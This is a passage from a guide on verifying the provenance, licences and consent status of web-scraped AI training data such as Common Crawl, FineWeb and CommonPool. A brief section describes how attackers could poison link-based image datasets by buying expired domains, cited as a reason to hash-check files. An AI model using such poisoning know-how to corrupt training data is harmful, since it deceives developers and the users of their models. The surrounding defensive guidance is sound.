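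In June another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter, which Tobitt (2026) saw and quotes in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*. The group's lawyers told Common Crawl to stop scraping, keeping or sharing members' protected content and to remove what it already held. They wrote that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed that it was complying, then said after long delays that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it. The lawyers were considering whether such statements amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation.

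A cease-and-desist letter gives one side's case, and no court has tested these allegations. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter itself. But the complaint about removals closely matches what Reisner reported seven months earlier, and part of that report rests on files that anyone can inspect.

Common Crawl has kept crawling. Its June crawl was already under way when Tobitt reported the letter, and Common Crawl released another 2.17 billion pages in September. That total doesn't show whether the September crawl left out the members' sites.

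### What Common Crawl gains

Common Crawl gives its archive away and depends on donations. The Elbaz family's foundation paid for nearly everything for about 15 years, and in 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic gave $250,000 each.

The two sides give very different impressions of Common Crawl's funding. Skrenta wrote that donations from organisations including AI companies were "a small fraction of our overall operating needs". The News/Media Alliance calculated from the tax filing for 2024 that over 60% of donated funds came from donors with close ties to leading AI companies or data brokers. Both could be accurate, because the first is a share of operating needs and the second is a share of donations. A user who wants to mention funding can check the filings, which are public.

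Skrenta also said that no donor controls what Common Crawl collects, publishes or removes. Outsiders can't test that, but they can see that the organisation wants AI developers to use its archive. In a 2025 blog post, it told website owners that blocking CCBot could keep them out of AI search, and that letting AI models train on their content was becoming as important as ordinary search rankings.

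Common Crawl's statements can be true despite these interests, which affect some statements more than others. Common Crawl gains nothing by recording the wrong date for a page, but it benefits if publishers believe it has dealt with their requests, since they might otherwise sue.

Common Crawl's critics have interests too. The Atlantic had sent the organisation a legal request, and the trade groups represent companies that want to sell licences to AI developers. This is a reason to give more weight to their claims based on the archive's files than to their descriptions of Common Crawl's motives.

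### Which claims a user can repeat, and how

Writers can easily turn a collector's promise into a fact by accident. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a paper about a Dutch training dataset, mentions in passing that Common Crawl and the Internet Archive "respect opt-outs". For Common Crawl, that could mean that CCBot obeys robots.txt, which outsiders can check. It could also mean that Common Crawl stops crawling sites whose owners complain, which it has promised to do, or that it deletes those sites' old pages, which Skrenta's explanation rules out for archives already published.

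A better sentence would name the speaker, the date and the kind of opt-out: "Common Crawl stated in November 2025 that its crawler honours robots.txt." If the claim is important to the project, users may be able to avoid relying on it by filtering the data themselves. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss language model, did this for opt-outs, according to Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*.

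The table suggests wording for a developer who uses a text dataset made from a 2021 Common Crawl archive and has run no checks of their own.

| Subject | Why the user can or can't rely on it | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
| Date and address of a page | Common Crawl recorded them itself, has no reason to misstate them, and publishes the files | "According to Common Crawl's records, CCBot fetched this page on 12 May 2021." |
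| Coverage | Staff describe the limits openly, against the common belief that the archive holds the whole web | "The archive is a sample that favours well-linked sites and English. It is not the whole web." |
| robots.txt | Common Crawl knows what its crawler did and outsiders can test it, but this user hasn't | "Common Crawl states that CCBot honours robots.txt. We did not check this for the pages we used." |
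| Paywalls | Common Crawl's promise is narrower than it sounds, and Reisner's account of the scripts stands unrebutted | "Common Crawl states that CCBot does not log in or bypass paywalls. Reisner reported that it saves articles whose text a script hides from non-subscribers. The dataset may contain such articles." |
| Removal requests | Common Crawl's statements to publishers conflict with its later explanation | "Common Crawl states that it does not edit published archives. Pages whose owners later asked for removal may still be in this dataset." |
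| Permission to train | Common Crawl leaves this to whoever uses the data | "Unknown. Common Crawl's publication of a page is not evidence of permission." |

The choice of verb matters most when describing removals. In the Dutch case, Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* reported that Common Crawl was removing over two million articles from its database. BREIN's annual report says Common Crawl made them "inaccessible", which fits Skrenta's description of hiding pages from the search tools. A developer who copied "removed" into a dataset's documentation would tell readers the articles are gone, when the archive files probably still contain them.

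## What provenance a user can verify, and how

Text from Common Crawl is easier to check than most scraped data because the archive still holds the source pages. A user can pick rows at random, fetch the archived page for each one and compare the text. Hugging Face's FineWeb is well suited to this because every row gives the crawl, the date and the archive file it came from.

### Fixing the version

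Hugging Face's dataset card for *FineWeb* lists five versions between April 2024 and July 2025, over which the dataset grew from about 15 trillion tokens to 18.5 trillion. In version 1.1.0, the curators replaced the data from 11 crawls because of a bug in how they had removed duplicates. In version 1.3.0, they added about 400 billion tokens that they had failed to process and removed some websites after a legal notice. If a developer writes only "we used FineWeb", readers can't tell which version it was or whether those websites were in the training data.

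The first step is to write down the commit hash, a long string that identifies one saved state of a repository. A branch name such as "main" isn't enough, because it can point to different files later. According to Hugging Face's *huggingface hub docs markdown sections*, a user can request a file by its commit hash but must give the full hash, not the seven-character short form.

Commit hashes can fail too, because a user might not be able to find a recorded commit after someone squashes the branch, which merges its earlier commits into one. The file listing of Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* shows that someone "super-squashed" a branch. An answer in the forum thread *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?* describes squashing as a way to reduce the number of commits, but also says that repositories are meant to keep their history.

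It is safer to also save a hash of each downloaded file. In *File checksums*, jwkirchenbauer asked for a way to test large downloads, and a Hugging Face staff member answered that the platform already names each large file in storage by its SHA-256 hash. The user can compute the SHA-256 hash of the downloaded file and compare it with that name. A match means the file arrived intact, though the curator may still have copied the pages incorrectly.

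Users should do all this before training. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a trained model's parameters don't link back to its data. Older versions of a source may also become inaccessible.

### How many rows to check

Checking 300 randomly drawn rows against their archived pages is enough to rule out a widespread fault. If 1% of the dataset's rows didn't match their pages, the chance that all 300 drawn rows would match is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So if the user finds no mismatch, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the mismatch rate is below about 1%.

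The table gives the highest mismatch rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For a sample with no mismatches, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of rows sampled.

| Rows checked | No mismatches | One mismatch | Three mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.77% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.26% |

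The size of the dataset hardly affects these limits, but a small rate matters more in a larger dataset, since 1% of 3 billion documents is 30 million.

The calculation assumes that every row had the same chance of selection. Using the first 300 rows of a file breaks this assumption, because they probably come from the same crawl. FineWeb takes up about 50 terabytes, so a user may prefer to draw from the curators' ready-made sample of 10 billion tokens, which takes up 27.6 gigabytes. But the user can then only relay the curators' claim that they chose that sample at random, and the card doesn't give the version they took it from. Users should also save the list of rows they drew so that somebody else can repeat the check.

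Faults tend to cluster in particular crawls. One of the two FineWeb corrections affected 11 crawls and the other affected nine, out of more than 100. If half the rows were wrong in a crawl that makes up 1% of the dataset, a sample of 300 rows from the whole dataset would miss the fault 22% of the time. Someone who trains on only a few crawls should draw a separate sample from each.

Some rows will be impossible to check, and the user should count these separately instead of dropping them. If 20 of 300 sampled rows can't be found in the archive and the other 280 match, the 95% upper limit on the mismatch rate is 1.1%, but only for rows that can be found.

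### Finding and fetching the archived page

Common Crawl publishes an index with every crawl. According to Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index*, each line lists one capture's address, time, server response code and digest (hash), along with the file, position and length of the archived record.

A user who searches by address alone can pick the wrong capture. In the documentation's example, a search of the October 2025 crawl for Common Crawl's "Get Started" page returns two captures with different digests, from 14 and 16 October. One address starts with "www" and the other doesn't. The user therefore also has to match the capture time, to the second. FineWeb's rows include that time and the archive's unique ID for the record, which the user can compare with the ID in the retrieved record.

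To fetch the second capture, the user requests 12,695 bytes starting at byte 160,581,106 of the named file. The whole file can be around 800 megabytes, but the server sends only the requested part, which unzips into the page and a header describing the capture. Since May 2026, a web page can do all this inside a browser, according to Common Crawl (2026). People who don't want to handle the archive's WARC format directly can convert files with warc2zip, which Common Crawl released this autumn.

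The index server strictly limits requests, so a user with 300 lookups should use the URL Index instead, which holds similar information in files that can be queried like a database. When Pavlov (2025), in *Retrieving WARC Records from WET Corpus at Scale*, asked Common Crawl's mailing list how to find millions of records, Nagel replied that he had matched up to 10 million in a single URL Index query. He recommended searching by the exact address where the user has it. FineWeb's example row puts the address inside angle brackets, which the user should remove first.

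An address that isn't in the index may still be in the archive. The page could have redirected CCBot elsewhere, and Common Crawl indexes redirects and errors separately. Common Crawl also blocks lookups of some publishers' pages in its public search tools without deleting the pages. A FineWeb user can instead download the whole archive file named in the row and search it for the record's ID. One dataset of paginated documents on Hugging Face also gives each record's position in the file, so its users don't need the index.

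### Comparing the text and the digest

Common Crawl's index lists a digest for each page, which is a SHA-1 hash of the page as the server sent it. The same digest is in the header of the archived record, but comparing the two isn't a test because Common Crawl wrote both. The user has to recompute the digest from the downloaded bytes, which warcio and FastWARC can do.

A digest check may fail because of the user's own processing. In *Combine individual downloaded warc.gz files?*, Boxman (2024) describes downloading millions of small records and repacking them into larger files, after which both tools reported occasional digest failures. It is best to test each record as it arrives, before changing anything.

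Some datasets include the digest. Each row of DCLM-baseline, DCLM's 3-billion-document text dataset, has Common Crawl's record ID, capture date and digest, and a field that shows whether the crawler cut the page short. If the row's digest matches the recomputed one, the row points to the right archived page. But the curator could have attached the wrong text to a correct digest, so the user still has to compare the row's text with the archived page.

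The dataset's text won't exactly match the archived page, because the dataset contains extracted text and the archive contains the page's code, including menus and footers. FineWeb's curators extracted the main text with Trafilatura, then replaced email addresses and public IP addresses with made-up ones. Running the same version of Trafilatura on the archived page produces text close to theirs.

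A user can then count how many of the row's five-word sequences also appear in the archived page. FineWeb's example row, a 53-word description of a peanut butter and jam crème brûlée crawled on 15 October 2021, contains 49 such sequences. If one word in the middle had been an email address, replacing it with a placeholder address would break five of them, and the share that match would fall to 90%. A pass mark of 95% would then reject a good row. The fix is to ignore placeholder addresses and set the pass mark before looking at any results.

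### The capture date and the site's crawler rules

A matching record also includes the capture date, which is when CCBot fetched the page. Someone may have written the page years earlier.

Once the user knows the crawl date, they can look for the robots.txt file that applied at the time. Nagel (2016), in *Data Sets Containing Robots.txt Files and Non-200 Responses*, announced that Common Crawl had begun to publish the robots.txt responses it received, starting with the August 2016 crawl. Common Crawl's *URL Index Subsets with Fewer than 900 Partitions per Crawl* confirms that earlier crawls have no such files. FineWeb includes 25 crawls from before August 2016, which supply about 18% of its text by the token counts on its card. For rows from those crawls, the archive has no record of the rules CCBot found.

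For later crawls, *Downloading the robots.txt files for all .com and .co.uk domains* (Sebastian, 2025), a mailing list post, explains how to find the robots.txt captures in the URL Index and download only the records needed. The user should take the last robots.txt capture made before the page was captured and check that it comes from the same host, since the "www" version of a site can have different rules. The archive keeps whatever the server returned, which is sometimes an error page instead of a set of rules. If the rules allowed CCBot to fetch the page, the user has verified that the crawler followed them for that page, but this does not settle whether the site consented.

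Several known faults in the archive can affect these checks. The table draws on the notice about missing files and on Common Crawl's *Errata*, which lists problems by crawl.

| Crawls | Known fault | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2012 | Common Crawl used an older file format, ARC | Use a tool that reads ARC files |
| 2013 to July 2016 | The archive has no robots.txt files or failed requests | Record the crawler rules as unknown |
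| Up to October 2016 | Common Crawl's plain-text versions can garble pages that don't use the UTF-8 character encoding | Compare with the page's code instead |
| August 2016 to November 2019 | The recorded fetch times for robots.txt may be wrong | Report the rule and mark its date as uncertain |
| September 2022 to October 2023 | A configuration error excluded some two-part country domains | Don't treat a site's absence as a refusal |

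### What "cryptographically verifiable provenance" covers

In its UK submission of 17 December 2024, Common Crawl wrote that it "provides cryptographically verifiable provenance for its data", which lets users confirm the data's authenticity and integrity. The submission didn't explain how. Two days later, Constellation Network (2024), a blockchain company, announced a system for validating the archive. In the announcement, Skrenta said Common Crawl was "looking forward to" making validation part of its standard release.

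In April 2025, Common Crawl (2025) said it planned to publish hashes of its crawl data on Constellation's blockchain and expected to do so "later this year". So the submission to the UK government used the present tense for something that was still at least partly a plan. The index documentation covers the SHA-1 digests and doesn't mention a blockchain.

Even a finished system would cover only part of a page's history. If a user's file matches a hash published by Common Crawl, the file hasn't changed since Common Crawl published the hash. This would help someone who got the archive from a third party more than someone who downloads it directly from Common Crawl, for whom it would mainly protect against later changes to the files. A blockchain could also replace SHA-1 with a stronger hash. SHA-1 is good at catching accidental changes but weaker against someone who prepares both versions in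 advance. In 2017, researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest.

Neither the digests nor the blockchain can prove that the website sent the page. CCBot often connects over encrypted links, which let it confirm that it has reached the right server, but the encryption leaves no signature on the page that other people could check later. The user therefore relies on Common Crawl on this point. The best available support is a capture of the same page from around the same date by another archive, such as the Wayback Machine.

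### When the dataset is a list of addresses

When a dataset is distributed as a table of URLs, the user usually has only a hash to check a new download against. Many of the images are also no longer available. Lee and colleagues could download only 77% of the smallest CommonPool, so a model trained on such a download is not trained on the curators' full dataset.

A larger and more recent download had a similar success rate. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports fetching 282.9 million images from DataComp links, 76.1% of those tried. After the paper's own quality checks, 39.6% were left. Most of the images removed at that stage had a shorter side under 256 pixels, so those losses reflect the paper's standards rather than link decay. A user who reports a "survival rate" should say whether it was measured before or after quality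 checks. The similar download rates don't show that links have stopped breaking, because the two teams may have tried different selections of links.

The missing images also differ a little from those that remain. Hong and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 failed and 1,000 successful downloads from CommonPool and found that the failed images were slightly larger on average, had more detected faces and matched their captions better. The Wayback Machine had records for 21.3% of the failed addresses, so a user can sometimes learn that an image once existed and roughly when. Captions stay in the table even when the images are gone, so if the photographer deletes Maria's portrait, the table still contains "Maria at the harbour".

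A working link can be more dangerous than a dead one because the content behind it may have changed, often by accident. A site may reuse a file name after a redesign, or a server may return a "not found" page in place of the picture. *Theia* (2026) describes a project that rebuilt part of Incidents1M, a dataset of disaster photographs released as links. To keep out partial downloads and error pages returned as images, its software saved each file under a temporary name until the whole file had arrived and passed a check. It replaced each link that failed permanently with another from the remaining 1.7 million until it had exactly 100,000 images.

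Checking that each file downloaded intact catches damaged files, but it doesn't detect a different picture at the same address. Replacing dead links favours the kind of site that stays online, and another team that ran the same software a year later would get a different set of 100,000 images.

Someone can also change the linked content on purpose. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) pointed out that whoever buys an expired domain controls every image address on it. They calculated that an attacker could have replaced 0.01% of LAION-400M, an image dataset released as links, by buying expired domains for about $60. That share is about 40,000 images. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) gives the same weakness as a reason not to train on LAION datasets at all.

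A small random sample will probably miss this attack. If 0.01% of a dataset's images are poisoned, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including any of them. The user has to check every file, which a computer can do by hashing each one and comparing the result with the hash in a table such as CommonPool's.

A strict hash check discards some harmless files, because a website that compresses its pictures more tightly changes their hashes without changing what they show. The check also misses pictures that were swapped before the curators downloaded them, between December 2022 and March 2023. If someone had swapped the picture at Maria's address in 2020, the table would contain the hash of the wrong picture, and every later download of it would pass. Anyone able to alter the table could also change the address and the hash together, which is another reason to record the table's commit hash.

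Curators can avoid most of these problems by storing the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose curators could do this because they understood the images to be in the public domain. Storing the images also spares the original hosts, often public institutions, the cost of serving the same files to every new user. The dataset can still change, because the maintainers replace images when necessary with similar ones from a reserve of about 25 million, so users also need to record its version. CommonPool's curators distributed a list of addresses instead, partly to avoid the legal problem of storing and sharing images that are mostly under other people's copyright.

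### What a perfect match can't tell the user

If all 300 rows match their archived pages, every digest is right and every robots.txt file allowed CCBot, the user knows that the dataset's text is what Common Crawl saved from those addresses. The welfare article from macdougal.com would pass all these checks, but they would not show whether the site had permission to publish an article with the New York Times Company's copyright line. They also would not show whether the people named in a page had agreed to appear in it.

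The checks also start from existing rows, so they can't find pages that a curator left out. They would miss duplicates too, because each copy matches its archived page. FineWeb's curators corrected faults of both kinds.

Users can identify some deletions by comparing versions. FineWeb's card doesn't name the websites the curators removed after the legal notice, but earlier versions remain available, so a user could list the sites that are in version 1.2.0 but not in 1.3.0. The curators have also published their processing code, so anyone can run it on one of Common Crawl's files and see which pages the filters reject. The output will contain extra duplicates, because the curators removed duplicates across a whole crawl at a time. If a curator deleted something before the first release and published neither the code nor the reason, nobody outside the project can find out.

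### Signed lists, checksums and proofs of training

Some newer proposals would automate parts of this checking. The simplest is to publish a machine-readable checksum for every file. Croissant, a metadata format for machine learning datasets, has a field for checksums, so a download tool could reject a changed file. A curator could also sign the list of checksums with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key could then confirm that the curator approved exactly those files, even in a copy uploaded by someone else. This would be useful for reuploaded datasets such as the duplicate of Recap-DataComp-1B, but a signature wouldn't show that the dataset is free of mistakes.

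Both measures cover only the dataset, but a regulator or customer may also want to know whether a company trained its model on the dataset it named. This is hard to check after training because tests on a finished model can't reliably show whether a particular record was in its training data. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) therefore propose, in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, that developers commit to their data before training.

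The system uses a Merkle tree, which hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. Changing any record changes that final hash. The developer publishes the final hash and can later show that a given record belongs to the dataset by supplying a short chain of other hashes, about 34 for a dataset the size of the full CommonPool. During training, the developer also produces a zero-knowledge proof that the model came from a public starting model, the declared settings and the data behind the published hash. This kind of proof lets others check that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the data.

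Checking the final proof takes less than 200 milliseconds, but producing it is slow. Each training step needed 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving, so 10,000 steps would take two to four days if the developer proved them one after another. The system also covers only a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters, which is far from proving how a large model was trained from scratch on trillions of tokens. The paper's survey of related work includes unrelated work on Wi-Fi eavesdropping and handwriting recognition, which is a reason to wait for another team to reproduce the system before depending on it.

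The commitment also covers a list of the data's sources and licences, but the proof would still pass if somebody entered the wrong licence for a source before training began.

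## Tracing licences back to their source

A dataset with the wrong licence can pass every check of hashes, dates and archived pages. To catch the mistake, the user has to find out who granted the licence and whether that person held the rights.

### What a dataset's licence covers

CommonPool's CC-BY-4.0 licence covers the URL table but not the images. The table also includes alt-text that the curators didn't write, such as the photographer's "Maria at the harbour". A phrase that short is unlikely to have copyright, but some alt-text is much longer. The curators can license what they added, such as the matching scores, but not the photographer's words or pictures. RedMonk, an analyst firm, stated the rule for AI models in *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026): "you may not convey rights you yourself do not have".

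ML Foundations' page for CommonPool explains that the CC-BY-4.0 licence covers the URL table and not the images, but the licence field in the dataset's metadata contains only "cc-by-4.0". Anyone who relies on that field alone will think CommonPool is free to reuse with credit. A developer who then writes "Training data: CommonPool (CC-BY-4.0)" describes the table correctly but misleads readers about the images. It would be more accurate to write "CC-BY-4.0 covers the URL table. The images have their own copyrights, and we did not trace their licences."

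Text datasets have similar layers. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, give the example of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Its creators took paragraphs from more than 500 Wikipedia articles and paid crowd workers to write more than 100,000 questions about them. They can license the questions, but Wikipedia's contributors wrote the paragraphs. Mahari and colleagues found that most developners seem to assume they alone own their datasets.

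Tracing raw web text back to its source often leads to a page whose owner granted no licence. Tracing is more useful for intermediate datasets, where someone set licence terms that someone later may have dropped.

### Finding the parents and reading their terms

The user first lists every dataset that went into this one, then the datasets those were built from, and so on until each source is traced to a website or an author, or can't be traced further. The list should include any AI model that generated part of the data, since its provider may restrict how people use the output.

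Licences are hard to trace in large collections. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) warn in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* that people who bundle hundreds of datasets often lose the record of where each came from. At LG AI Research, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, compared legal experts with software that searches the web for a dataset's sources and their terms. The experts missed more than 35% of the sources, and the software missed fewer than 19%.

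The next step is to look up each parent's licence where its authors published it, not where somebody uploaded a copy. Mahari and colleagues did this when they audited 1,858 datasets for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts a model to particular tasks. For each dataset, they collected the licences given in the paper and on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. They accepted only a licence that the dataset's own authors had given to the data, which excluded licences for code in the same repository and Hugging Face labels added by anyone other than the dataset's creator.

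Mahari and colleagues found 432 datasets whose creators had limited them to non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face listed a commercial licence for 122 of these and no licence for another 217. The researchers think contributors often mistook a code licence for a data licence. Some of the 122 are debatable, because the audit counted OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial licence. Those terms forbid using OpenAI's output to build competing models, and whether they bind people who never used its service is disputed.

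That audit is now three years old, and the maintainers may have corrected individual labels since then. But missing licences are still common. In May 2026, RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million models on Hugging Face and found that almost 70% had no licence.

Once the user has the parents' licences, they can sort them by whether they require credit, require the same terms for adapted versions, or prohibit commercial use. If a dataset has several licences, Mahari and colleagues apply the strictest terms on each point. This rule can't settle every conflict. If two parents have different share-alike licences, each licence requires adaptations to carry its own terms, so a merged dataset may be unable to satisfy both.

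Kim and colleagues turned the same idea into a score. They rate each dataset from 1 (most risk) to 5 (least) on 14 criteria, such as the right to modify the data and the presence of personal data. For the traced score, they take the lowest rating that the dataset or any of its ancestors received on each criterion, then add up these ratings using fixed weights. Suppose there were only two criteria with equal weight, and one parent scored 5 and 1 while the other scored 1 and 5. Each parent would average 3, but a dataset that merged them would score 1 on both criteria, so it would be rated riskier than either parent.

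Judged by their own licence terms, 2,852 datasets looked safe for commercial use, but only 605 (21%) still did after tracing. UltraFeedback is labelled MIT, a short licence that allows almost any reuse, but it failed because it traces back to Common Crawl and OpenAI's GPT-4. The scheme grades raw web data as high-risk, so a dataset made from Common Crawl fails almost automatically. The 21% therefore reflects one company's estimate of legal risk, not court rulings.

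Software is still much faster than a human reviewer. Sohn (2025) reports that LG's system takes about 53 seconds and $0.29 per dataset, against more than 2,400 seconds for a reviewer. For the 152 open datasets in Marin's mixture, that is about two and a quarter hours and $44, against roughly 100 hours for a reviewer. According to *About NEXUS*, the page for LG AI Research's public database of results, lawyers check the findings but LG can't guarantee their accuracy. Users could let the software list the parents, then read the licences of the largest ones themselves.

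### Recording a missing licence as missing

Researchers disagree about what a missing licence means. Mahari and colleagues argue that creators who attach no licence have imposed no conditions, so a developer can often treat the dataset as commercially usable, depending on the country and the developer's tolerance for risk. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, treat a missing licence as all rights reserved. Their reading is the better default because copyright arises automatically, so a user without a licence needs a legal exception.

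A user who finds no licence can write "No licence found on the dataset's page, in its GitHub repository or in its paper, searched on 5 December 2026" rather than guess that the dataset is "free to use". The label "other" needs checking, since it can mean that the publisher wrote custom terms. RedMonk gives the example of some Kimi and Mistral models, whose "Modified MIT License" is no longer the MIT licence.

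### How often licence terms reach the application

Licence laundering is the loss or replacement of upstream licence terms as data passes into other datasets, models and applications. Jewitt and colleagues measured it in July 2026. They used the tags on Hugging Face model pages to link datasets to the models trained on them, then searched GitHub for applications that call those models. This gave 232,270 chains of one dataset, one model and one application, and they recorded the licence label of each item.

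In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the dataset, model and application had no declared licence. Popular datasets appear in many chains, so the share of datasets without a licence may differ. ImageNet-1K, a standard set of labelled photographs, has no declared licence, but 208 of the 243 models trained on it do, and those 243 models are used in 1,709 applications. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a model had a licence and its dataset didn't, so looking up a few well-known datasets will catch many of these cases. A dataset's declared licence can also be baseless. Books3, for example, contained pirated books but circulated under an MIT licence.

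The other 87,639 chains had a declared licence at all three points, so the researchers could test whether the terms carried over. In 37.5% of them, at least one kind of term disappeared along the way.

| Kind of licence | Examples | What it asks of the next person | How often the label carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache-2.0 | Keep the licence text and copyright notice | 95.1% from dataset to application |
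| Share-alike | CC BY-SA | Release adapted versions under the same terms | 4.7% from dataset to application |
| Copyleft | GPL | Release derived software, with its source code, under the same terms | 0.9% from dataset to model, 39.0% from model to application |
| Machine learning licences | OpenRAIL, Llama Community License | Avoid listed uses, such as surveillance | 55.8% from dataset to model, 4.2% from model to application |
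| Restrictive Creative Commons | NonCommercial, NoDerivatives | Avoid commercial use, or don't share changed versions | Under 7% from dataset to application |

The end-to-end survival rate was below 7% for every licence category except permissive. If every developer chose a permissive licence without looking upstream, permissive terms would always survive and all others would disappear. The results are close to that pattern. When a dataset had copyleft terms, the model's label was permissive in 93.1% of cases. The higher survival rate for permissive terms therefore doesn't show that developers take more care over them.

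The study covers a small part of Hugging Face, because only 7.1% of models there declare their training data. Publishers who declare it may be more or less careful than the rest. Jewitt and colleagues also read labels rather than licence documents and counted "other" as no licence, so the 62.3% may be somewhat too high. They left out 12.2% of the chains they had assembled because a label didn't fit any of their categories.

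A licence label can carry over even when the next person hasn't met the licence's terms. MIT and Apache-2.0 allow nearly any reuse, but anyone who passes on a copy must include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. The same team had checked for these in an audit published in February 2026. They found the full licence text in 3.5% of 1,015 datasets with a permissive label, 4.2% of 4,077 models and 91.9% of 16,408 GitHub applications. GitHub developers usually put a licence file in the repository, whereas Hugging Face uploaders mostly just name a licence in the card.

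The team then took the few datasets and models that had both the licence text and a copyright notice, and searched for the notice downstream. The dataset's notice appeared in the model in 16 of 58 links (28%), and the model's notice appeared in the application in 121 of 2,104 links (6%). The search looked for the same wording, so it would have counted a rewritten credit as missing. These figures may change in the final version of the audit, because SAILResearch (2026), the team's software account, announced in June that it had rebuilt the data with a stricter test of whether an application uses a model.

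### Tracing one model: all-MiniLM-L6-v2

The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns a sentence into 384 numbers, which software can compare to find sentences with similar meanings. Jewitt and colleagues found it in 1,656 GitHub applications. Its official page, sentence-transformers' *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, has an Apache-2.0 label and lists 21 training datasets. Jewitt and colleagues traced these datasets and found that nine had no declared licence and three had share-alike terms. An application developer who relied on the Apache-2.0 label would not know this.

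The list of 21 datasets is also incomplete. A copy of the model card for Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* has a table that breaks down 1.17 billion sentence pairs by source. Reddit comments from 2015 to 2018 are the largest source, with 726 million pairs (62%), but they aren't among the declared datasets. Two smaller sources, SQuAD 2.0 and the COCO image captions, are also missing. Checking the licences of all 21 datasets would therefore cover 38% of the pairs.

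The model's developers trained on only part of the data in the table. They ran 100,000 steps of 1,024 pairs, about 102 million pairs in all, and drew from each source according to weights in a configuration file. A user would have to read that file to find out how much Reddit text they used. The developers also started from an existing model, MiniLM-L6-H384-uncased, whose training data has to be traced separately.

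An older copy of the official repository's file list includes no licence file. Anyone who ships the model in a product would have to add the Apache-2.0 text themselves.

A developer who has read these pages but hasn't opened the 21 datasets could write: "The publisher labels this model Apache-2.0. According to Jewitt and colleagues, nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms. The largest source in the training table, Reddit comments, is not declared, and we have not traced its terms."

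### Whether a model inherits its data's terms

Some of these "lost" obligations may never have applied. Share-alike terms bind people who share an adapted version of a work, and Mahari and colleagues explain that it is unclear whether a trained model counts as a derivative work of its data. If it doesn't, MiniLM's publisher was free to choose Apache-2.0 despite the three share-alike datasets, and some of the terms that Jewitt and colleagues count as laundered did not apply beyond the dataset.

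Jewitt and colleagues' figures for applications are open to a different objection, because an application's licence normally covers only its own code. They found that 314 of 321 applications built on StarCoder, a code-writing model with a machine learning licence, had dropped that kind of licence, and they count all 314 as laundering. But a developer whose MIT-licensed program downloads StarCoder hasn't claimed that StarCoder is under MIT too. Still, people who read only the application's licence won't learn that StarCoder's terms prohibit some uses.

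MiniLM's nine unlicensed datasets remain a problem even if a model isn't a derivative work of its training data, because training involves copying the data, and copying protected material requires permission or a legal exception. Non-commercial terms raise a similar problem because they limit what people may do with the copy. Wukong100m, an image-text dataset whose licence prohibits commercial use, has 89 downstream models, and none has a restrictive Creative Commons licence. Even if their publishers could license the models however they liked, a company that trained one for profit might still have exceeded what the dataset's licence allowed.

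Longpre and colleagues argue that US fair use, which permits some copying without permission, is unlikely to cover datasets made specifically for training. Fair use is easier to claim for newspaper articles, because training on them differs more from their original use.

The argument doesn't apply when someone merges one dataset into another. Merging SQuAD into a larger collection passes on Wikipedia's paragraphs themselves, not a model's parameters, so the share-alike terms on those paragraphs still matter. For a model, the user can report the upstream terms without deciding the legal question: "Three training datasets have share-alike terms. We have not determined whether these apply to the model."

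## Recording consent and refusal

Most web pages have no licence to trace, but the user can still record whether anyone agreed or objected to this use of the material.

### Consent, silence and refusal

Consent ordinarily means that someone asked and the other person agreed. Rendle, Archer and colleagues (2025), in *A Thousand Times No*, call services that work this way opt-in and give Spotify as an example. An opt-out service, such as YouTube, uses copyrighted material unless the rightsholder objects.

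Scraped datasets resemble opt-out datasets, except that nobody tells the owners. Lee and colleagues criticize opt-out schemes because many owners don't know that scraping and training take place. A photographer who has never heard of CommonPool can't object to it, so the lack of an objection is weak evidence of agreement.

The record therefore has to show whether somebody asked for and received consent, the user found no objection, or the user found a refusal. It should also name the person each finding concerns. For Maria's portrait, the site's robots.txt might allow every crawler while the photographer has written "All rights reserved" into the image file, and Maria's wishes would still be unknown.

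Consent of the first kind is very rare in scraped data. A few sites come close by allowing a specific crawler by name in robots.txt. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) describes sites, mostly news outlets, that block the popular AI crawlers except one, which they allow because they have a licensing agreement with its operator. Such an exception doesn't give anyone else permission.

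Silence is much more common. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the robots.txt files of 569 startup websites on 7 October 2026 and found that 467 (82%) named no AI crawler, including 73 that had no robots.txt at all. Some of those operators may welcome AI training and some may oppose it, but many have probably never considered it. It would therefore be accurate to write that 82% of sites did not object in robots.txt, but not that they consented.

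### Where to look for a refusal

| Channel | Who writes it | What the user needs to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Site operator | The site's address and a date | Covers visits to one address, not copies of the work elsewhere |
| Terms of service | Site operator | The address of the page | Somebody has to read them, and old versions can be hard to find |
| Copyright notice | Rights owner or publisher | The caption, page text or picture | Claims ownership but usually doesn't mention training |
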